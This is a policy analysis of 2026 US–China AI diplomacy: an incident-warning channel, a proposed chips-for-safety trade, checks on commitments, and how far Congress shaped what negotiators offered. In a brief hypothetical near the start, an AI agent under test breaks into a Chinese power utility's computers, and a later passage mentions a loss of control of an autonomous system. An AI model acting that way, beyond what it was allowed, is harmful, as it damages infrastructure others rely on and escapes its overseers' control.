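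The White House has not defined what counts as an incident. Bessent's September proposal covered only incidents that amounted to national security events, and he later spoke of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a country's own models. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

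Two imaginary cases show why these details matter. In the first, an AI agent that an American company is testing breaks into the computers of a Chinese power utility. The company tells the US government, and officials must decide within hours whether this is a national security event. A warning would help the utility shut the agent out, but it would also mean admitting that an American system had attacked Chinese infrastructure. Chinese officials might suspect that the break-in was really spying and not an accident. A threshold agreed in advance would make the decision easier, because officials could say they were following a routine.

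In the second case, criminals modify a Chinese open-weight model and use it to disable American hospitals. The developer may not know about the attack, in which case Beijing would have nothing to report unless the duty to warn also covered dangerous abilities that a developer finds before publishing a model. Such a warning could prevent more harm than one sent after an attack.

A warning about an AI-discovered flaw in widely used software would help the other government protect its networks, but it could also help that government's hackers attack unpatched systems. American officials have particular reason to worry because China requires researchers to report such flaws to the state first. The two governments could reduce the risk by limiting the first message to the time of the incident, the kind of system affected and whether the danger continues.

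A direct line between the two governments also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his US counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon. A line between technical staff might work better than one between ministers, because answering it would carry less political meaning. The Asia Society article warns that approval from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. The United States could assign much of that work to CAISI, its AI testing center. China's nearest equivalent is a network of research institutions, so Beijing would have to decide which of them could speak for the government.

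Mistrust is also an obstacle, but experts consulted for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for cooperation where both countries are vulnerable, as in cybersecurity. This seems right for attacks by criminals, but neither government is likely to report an incident that exposes its own hacking operations. The two militaries are separately working on an agreement about crisis communication, which might be better suited to incidents involving weapons. In September, the Chinese government said the militaries would conclude it as soon as possible.

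### The chips-for-safety bargain

The results so far have cost both governments very little. Some people who want stronger commitments have considered trading chips for safety. Neither government has announced such an offer. The trade would make sense for the United States only if all of these claims are true:

1. Beijing wants American computing power enough to accept limits on Chinese AI in return.
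2. It can promise something that would make AI safer, and can make Chinese companies comply.
3. The United States could discover a violation in time to respond.
4. The added safety would be worth more than the part of the American lead that the chips gave away.

Chinese companies clearly want more computing power and rent it abroad to get it. What the Chinese government wants is less clear, because it has discouraged purchases of both the H20 and the H200. Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" for H200s to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were many years behind. If he is right about the motive, offering more H200s would gain the United States almost nothing in a negotiation. A serious offer would have to include Blackwell chips, which the pending defense bill would ban, or access to rented ones, which the November 16 rule restricts.

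Beijing could probably enforce a promise on its own companies more easily than Washington could. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required security assessments for many generative AI services before companies offer them to the public. These assessments mostly cover political content, but regulators could add tests for skills such as hacking or designing biological weapons. They might not enforce those tests against a favored company, especially if its model were useful to the army.

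Some promises would also be much easier to check than others:

| Chinese commitment | How the United States could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Repeat the tests on published weights | Closed models, and models a company uses only internally |
| Keep the weights of the most dangerous models private | Watch for public releases | Secret transfers and theft |
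| Limit the size of training runs | Inspect large data centers and monitor their power use | Training spread across small or foreign sites |
| Report serious incidents | Compare reports with incidents that American agencies detect | Incidents that outsiders never see |
| Keep humans in military decisions | Very little without access to military systems | Almost any violation |

A limit on training would do the most to slow a race, but inspectors would need access that neither government has offered.

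### Why some supporters of talks reject the trade

The Biden administration opened the Geneva talks while tightening chip controls. Its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, later criticized Trump's decision to sell H200 chips to China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also supported strict chip controls while seeing a shared US–Chinese interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists.

One reason to separate safety from chips is that Beijing could drop a safety promise the day after receiving chips that can run for years and that Washington cannot take back. Moolenaar's general distrust of Chinese commitments leads to the same conclusion, but this argument doesn't assume that Chinese leaders are unusually dishonest, and it would apply to any rival whose interests might change.

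The United States may also not need to offer concessions for modest steps. China accepted the nuclear statement and the incident channel without any announced concession on chips, presumably because it also wants to avoid an accidental war or an AI disaster. If Washington began offering concessions for such steps, Beijing would have a reason to withhold the next one until it was offered more. This argument is weaker for commitments that require greater sacrifice. Neither China nor the United States has accepted any limit on its most capable models without getting something in return.

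Supporters of talks worry about tying the incident channel to a dispute that neither side expects to resolve soon. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. If safety talks depended on chip licenses, a new export rule could shut them down in the same way. Trump and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen three days after Commerce issued such a rule, which suggests that keeping the subjects separate has some practical value.

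A smaller American lead could also affect safety. A developer that is comfortably ahead can spend an extra month on testing, but it may feel unable to if a rival is close behind. Giving China more chips could therefore make American companies less careful. It could also make China more careful, since a country that fears falling permanently behind may take more risks to catch up. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the bargain's value depends heavily on the answer.

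### The best case for it

Supporters of the bargain can point out that Trump already allowed H200 sales to China for a share of the proceeds, without asking for any safety commitment. If the United States is going to let some chips go to China anyway, it could at least get something more useful than a few hundred million dollars. The offer also loses value as Huawei's chips improve, so a bargain that is possible in 2027 might not be possible in 2030.

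In a careful version, Washington could let approved Chinese companies rent Blackwell chips in data centers outside China for 90 days at a time, rather than buy them. In return, Beijing would stop its developers from publishing the weights of any model that exceeded an agreed threshold for cyberattack capability. Both governments would run the same tests, and the rentals would end if a Chinese company published a model above the threshold.

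This would answer several of the objections. The United States could cut off rented computing within hours. It could also see whether China was complying, because any release would be public. The commitment would reduce criminal misuse of Chinese open-weight models, which bans on American use cannot prevent. Beijing would also be giving up a real advantage, because free models have helped Chinese companies win users around the world.

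The plan still has serious weaknesses. Ending the rentals would not undo the benefit to a Chinese company, which would keep whatever it trained during the 90 days. Washington could punish a forbidden release but could not recall the model. Beijing has spent years trying to reduce its dependence on American technology, so it might also refuse to let its leading companies rely on data centers that an American official could switch off. Even a willing Chinese government would want to know whether the offer would survive the next vote in Congress.

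## How far Congress explains what US negotiators offered

Through November 2026, Congress had barred very few offers by law. A president could still have offered Beijing Blackwell chips, kept most of the American market open to Chinese models, exchanged testing methods or proposed limits on both countries' AI. If Congress affected the talks, it did so mainly because officials expected a fight with it and left some offers out. That kind of influence exists but is hard to detect, because it involves no vote or veto.

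### The six cases compared

| Case | Instrument | Whom it bound | Kind of offer it touched | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 call for an AGI race | Advisory recommendation | Nobody | Limits on American AI | Congress did not create the program |
| Select Committee inquiries | Reports, hearings and letters | Nobody | Chips; market access | The White House adopted the distillation charge but held back on blacklisting |
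| Bills against Chinese models | One enacted defense law; several pending bills | The Pentagon, its contractors and intelligence agencies | Market access | DeepSeek lost military and intelligence use; the private market stayed open |
| 2025 fight over chip licenses | Letters, an amendment and a nonbinding resolution | Nobody | Chips | Trump allowed the H20 and H200 and dropped the Blackwell idea |
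| Fiscal 2027 defense bill | Pending statute | Nobody yet; it would bind Commerce and chip companies | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Congressional leaders had not released a final text by December 5 |
| AI talks, 2024–2026 | Warnings, letters and bills around the summits | Nobody | Mostly chips | Washington announced no chip concession; both governments agreed to an incident channel |

The DeepSeek ban is the only measure in the table that has legally bound officials. The defense bill would restrict them much more, but all five rounds of talks took place before Congress could pass it.

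Some Republicans now admit that Congress did not restrain Trump. In a television interview taped on December 3, Don Bacon of Nebraska said his party had "by and large" been a rubber stamp for two years, according to ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026). Mike Turner of Ohio complained that the administration had not shared information with the House and the House had left its own Intelligence Committee out of its inquiry. Members can hardly bargain over the next approval if they do not know what Commerce has already approved. The record supports Bacon and Turner, since Trump allowed both the H20 and the H200 sales over objections from both parties, though they also had reason to distance themselves from him a month after a heavy election defeat.

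### What Congress did to each kind of offer

Congress has made it harder for presidents to offer chips. A president who approves a sale can expect hostile letters and hearings, and Commerce attached conditions to H200 sales that resemble those in the GAIN AI Act. The defense bill would go further and prevent negotiators from offering Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

Congress also affects a less visible offer, a promise not to add new restrictions, which may be what Beijing wants most. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) argues that Chinese officials will tolerate the existing controls as long as Washington does not suddenly escalate them. In a Stanford University forum, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought the central purpose of the May 2026 summit was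 to reaffirm a pledge from Busan that neither country would take steps the other saw as a major escalation. He saw no sign that the leaders had reaffirmed it.

A president can keep only part of such a promise, because he can tell Commerce to wait, as the administration did when it held off blacklisting DeepSeek, but he cannot guarantee that Congress won't pass the MATCH Act. Members introduced more than 20 chip bills after the H200 approval, and although none had become law, they made his restraint less valuable to Beijing. Commerce also gave Beijing reason to doubt the promise when it tightened the rules on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

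On market access, Congress has removed only military and intelligence use of DeepSeek, and a president can still offer to leave private customers alone.

Congress has not interfered with the exchange of warnings and testing methods, and many Democrats have encouraged it. The chip measures headed for the defense bill would not affect the exchange.

Congress also has not ruled out limits on American AI. It did not take up the idea of a race to AGI, and it made human control of nuclear weapons US policy. Trump has been the main obstacle to a broader limit.

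### Rival explanations

Separating Congress's influence from other causes would require knowing what Beijing asked for, which offers American officials considered and rejected, and what reasons they gave each other. The public record contains one detailed account of such a discussion, about Blackwell in October 2025. The rest of the evidence is officials' public statements and the order of events.

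One explanation is that Beijing did not ask for chips because it wants to make its own. The H200 is a fairly good test, since Washington was willing to sell it and China still bought few. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society told DigiChina that earlier openings had been "effectively dead on arrival" because Beijing slowed purchases while officials argued about dependence on American technology. She said China also has security hawks, who would accept American chips only as a short-term bridge. Greer's statement that the two sides did not discuss chip controls in May fits this account.

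His September statement that the talks excluded them fits it less well, because it suggests Washington had set a limit in advance. Trivium and Stanciuc also disagree about what Beijing wanted. Trivium thought easing the controls was no longer a top Chinese priority, while Stanciuc said Beijing had sought this more consistently than anything else. Both could be partly right, because the controls cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips. A country that wants to make its own chips needs the H200 less but needs the best equipment more. That aim can explain the weak demand for H200s, but not why Washington kept equipment out of the talks.

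American controls encouraged China's drive for self-reliance, but the main chip controls of 2022 and 2023 came from the Commerce Department under Biden, not from legislation passed by Congress.

Another explanation is that hawks inside the administration made the decisions. This explanation has the best evidence of any for the Blackwell decision, because reporters described who opposed the sale and what they argued. The reporting on the 2026 talks is much less detailed. AsiaOne noted that Bessent had voiced differences with Lutnick over chip restrictions after the Nvidia scandal. In November he played them down, saying officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions." There was some disagreement, but it is unclear what each man wanted to offer China or whether either mentioned Congress.

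Trump's own views best explain why the United States did not offer to limit its AI. On September 22, two days before he received Xi in Washington, he told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). In the same speech, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared warnings about it to failed predictions about global warming (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). If Trump had wanted a limit but feared Congress, he would probably have shown some interest in one and blamed Congress. He did neither, although 17 senators asked him on September 23 to consider a joint pause with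 China.

Trump may also deserve credit for the talks themselves. Bessent said Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A cabinet member has reason to credit the president, but his account is consistent with Trump's liking for personal agreements with Xi and his dislike of rules that would slow American companies.

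AI and chip companies wanted different policies. Nvidia's lobbying helps explain why Trump approved chip sales that Congress opposed. But Anthropic supports strict chip controls, and its chief executive and OpenAI's were on their way to the UN to ask for AI oversight as Trump was rejecting it (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). If companies had decided what the negotiators offered, the talks would probably have produced more chip sales, some limits on AI, or both. They produced neither, so industry seems to have had more influence over chip licenses than over diplomacy.

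That leaves chipmaking equipment and Blackwell chips as the offers where Congress could have mattered most. In both cases, officials and lawmakers wanted the same thing, so their influence is hard to separate. The fate of the chip measures in the defense bill may help. If they fail and Trump soon offers Xi Blackwell chips, fear of Congress was probably holding him back. If he still doesn't, his advisers or his own judgment would be the better explanation.

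### Agreements made while pressure was high

The incident channel and the military understanding seem to be evidence against congressional influence. Trump and Xi agreed to the channel in September, the same week Schumer accused Trump of negotiating away export controls. In November, they discussed keeping humans in military decisions while Republican leaders were coming to support new chip limits because of the Nvidia scandal. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

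Lawmakers made many complaints about that summit, mostly about other subjects. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) quotes Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, accusing Trump of "giving away the store" on trade. Jeff Merkley, also an Oregon Democrat, objected that Republicans had blocked his resolution against China's intimidation of critics abroad. Senators from both parties asked Trump to press Xi to release detained pastors and members of religious minorities. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised the two presidents for working together but warned against taking China's progress in AI lightly.

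None of the criticism in that article concerned incident warnings. This is weak evidence, because IANS published the article before the White House announced the agreement. But Bessent had described his proposal to reporters four days earlier, so senators had some opportunity to criticize it.

Hawks probably let the channel go ahead because it doesn't weaken anything they are trying to protect. It gives China no chips, and Bessent presented it as a way to communicate rather than a treaty, so the Senate did not have to vote. He made a similar case for the military understanding, saying that requiring a human to launch a major operation had "nothing to do with competition."

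Hawks might object if the channel began to carry something more valuable. If CAISI sent Beijing a test that also showed Chinese developers how to make their models better at finding software flaws, Moolenaar could treat the exchange as a technology transfer, and Congress could try to cut off money for it, as it did with NASA. His indifference to a simple warning system would be weak evidence of how he would respond to such a test.

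The results are consistent with Congress having limited the negotiators to offers that conceded little, but they would also be expected from two governments that distrust each other, with or without Congress. China had its own reasons to accept a channel. Lee told DigiChina that Anthropic's release of Mythos to a limited group had made Chinese officials worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them and leave Chinese networks exposed. A warning system addresses part of that fear without any American concession. The two agreements show that hawkish pressure did not block all AI diplomacy, but they cannot show how many offers of larger concessions it discouraged.

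### Members of Congress who want talks

Democrats have made most of the proposals for AI talks with China. In 2025, arguments for contact were more often about the whole relationship. Adam Smith, for example, called for coexistence after returning from China that September. According to The Star, his delegation was one of two bipartisan delegations to visit within nine months. By September 2026, members were asking for specific agreements on AI.

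On September 18, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led a letter from 29 House Democrats to Rubio and Bessent. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists four requests:

- common safety standards and "red lines" that neither country would cross;
- a standing channel for emergencies and unusual events;
- action to keep advanced AI from spreading to third parties;
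- contact between American and Chinese researchers on safety.

Two days later Bessent proposed the incident channel. The letter probably did not cause the proposal, because he had been leading preparations since at least July and Nikkei had already reported some of the AI subjects the Americans planned to raise. The letter did show that some Democrats would support him.

In the senators' more ambitious letter of September 23, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced models. They wanted "technological verification of any agreed upon terms," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development and compared the task to nuclear arms control with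 the Soviet Union, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). But they did not want Congress or AI companies to wait for Beijing before strengthening safeguards at home.

The same day, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, presented a bill to ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and require that department to work with the State Department toward international bans. Roll Call quotes Casar acknowledging that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The diplomacy requirement is meant to address that objection, but the American pause would not depend on the diplomacy succeeding, so China could keep developing while American companies waited. Supporters could reply that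 a country should not build a system it cannot control just because a rival might.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, was more moderate, calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards." In October, after Trump and Xi had agreed to the incident channel, Maria Cantwell of Washington included a US–China hotline in a six-point plan for regulating AI, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). The hotline would cover loss of control of an autonomous system and other serious malfunctions. In November, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, argued that the dialogue should continue and that China does not want rogue AI agents hacking its systems either, according to Robles and DiMolfetta's *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (2026).

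These proposals have much less support than chip controls. About one in seven House Democrats signed the House letter, and 17 of the 47 members of the Senate Democratic caucus signed Van Hollen's. No Republican signed either letter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved both chip tracking and the AI OVERWATCH Act almost unanimously. Signature counts may understate support for talks, since many members who agree with a letter never sign it, and Daines favored contact but signed neither. Still, there is no sign that a formal AI treaty could get the two-thirds of senators it would need.

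Some supporters of talks share positions with the hawks. Warren signed Van Hollen's letter and also sponsors the AI OVERWATCH Act. McGovern, who helped write the law against Uyghur forced labor, signed the House letter. Meeks criticized Trump in 2025 for treating export controls as a bargaining tool. Their position is consistent if safety agreements work like arms control, in which both countries accept the same limit and neither gives the other anything else in return. Their position rules out a bargain in which the United States supplies chips in return for China's restraint.

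That combination could matter more in January 2027. Like Warren on Senate Banking, Meeks on House Foreign Affairs and Cantwell on Senate Commerce are their party's senior members, so they will probably chair those committees. They could hold hearings on how the incident channel works and propose money for CAISI to staff it, but they cannot make Trump negotiate a pause he does not want.

### Whether a stubborn Congress helps negotiators

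Some limits imposed by a legislature can strengthen a negotiator. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer who can show that he is unable to give more ground may force the other side to concede more.

Suppose, for example, that Beijing would agree to test its models before release in return for at least 50,000 H200s, and the president would privately allow as many as 200,000. They could settle on any number in between, and a good Chinese negotiator might get 150,000. If both sides know that Congress will block any sale above 80,000, China can get at most 80,000, so the United States would obtain the same commitment for about half as many chips. But if Congress will block any sale above 40,000, no deal is possible.

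The political scientist Robert Putnam developed this point in a 1988 article about leaders who negotiate abroad and at home at the same time, which he called two-level games. He also warned that a leader may make a promise sincerely and then fail to get it approved. In the example, suppose Beijing thinks there is an even chance that Congress will block the 80,000 chips after the president has promised them. The offer is then worth only 40,000 chips on average, which is less than Beijing's minimum. Uncertainty about what Congress will do can therefore prevent a deal, even though a limit that everyone knows in advance can improve the terms.

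Congress has both helped and hindered US negotiators. In 1981, while the Senate was considering a bill to cap imports of Japanese cars at 1.6 million a year, Japan agreed to hold its exports to 1.68 million. The threat helped because Japan could avoid a legislated cap by making a concession. In 1972 the Nixon administration promised the Soviet Union normal trade terms, but Congress then made those terms depend on freer emigration, so the administration could no longer deliver what it had promised. Moscow refused to put the trade agreement into effect in January 1975.

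The distillation bill is closer to the Japanese case, because Chinese developers could avoid sanctions by changing their behavior. A ban on Blackwell sales is closer to the Soviet case, because the president could not allow the sales whatever China promised. The review of H200 licenses falls between the two, since it would delay a promised sale but probably not stop it.

Many hawks do not want a stronger bargaining position on chips. Warren wants Congress to set export policy by law, and in her view a president who cannot offer Blackwell chips has lost no leverage, because he should never have used them to bargain. That position is reasonable for someone who thinks no Chinese safety commitment would be worth the chips, but harder to defend for someone who wants China to accept inspections and has no other inducement to propose. The senators would answer that the United States should accept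 inspections too.

Congress could keep some of the leverage by saying in advance what would change its mind. In the Trade Act of 1974, which also upset the Soviet agreement, Congress promised to vote on certain trade deals by a deadline and without amendments if negotiators consulted it first. A chip law could similarly let the president license a limited number of restricted chips once American inspectors had confirmed that China was keeping a specific commitment. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as Banks introduced it, has no such provision. Many hawks would probably oppose adding one because it would give Beijing a way to bargain for the chips they are trying to withhold.
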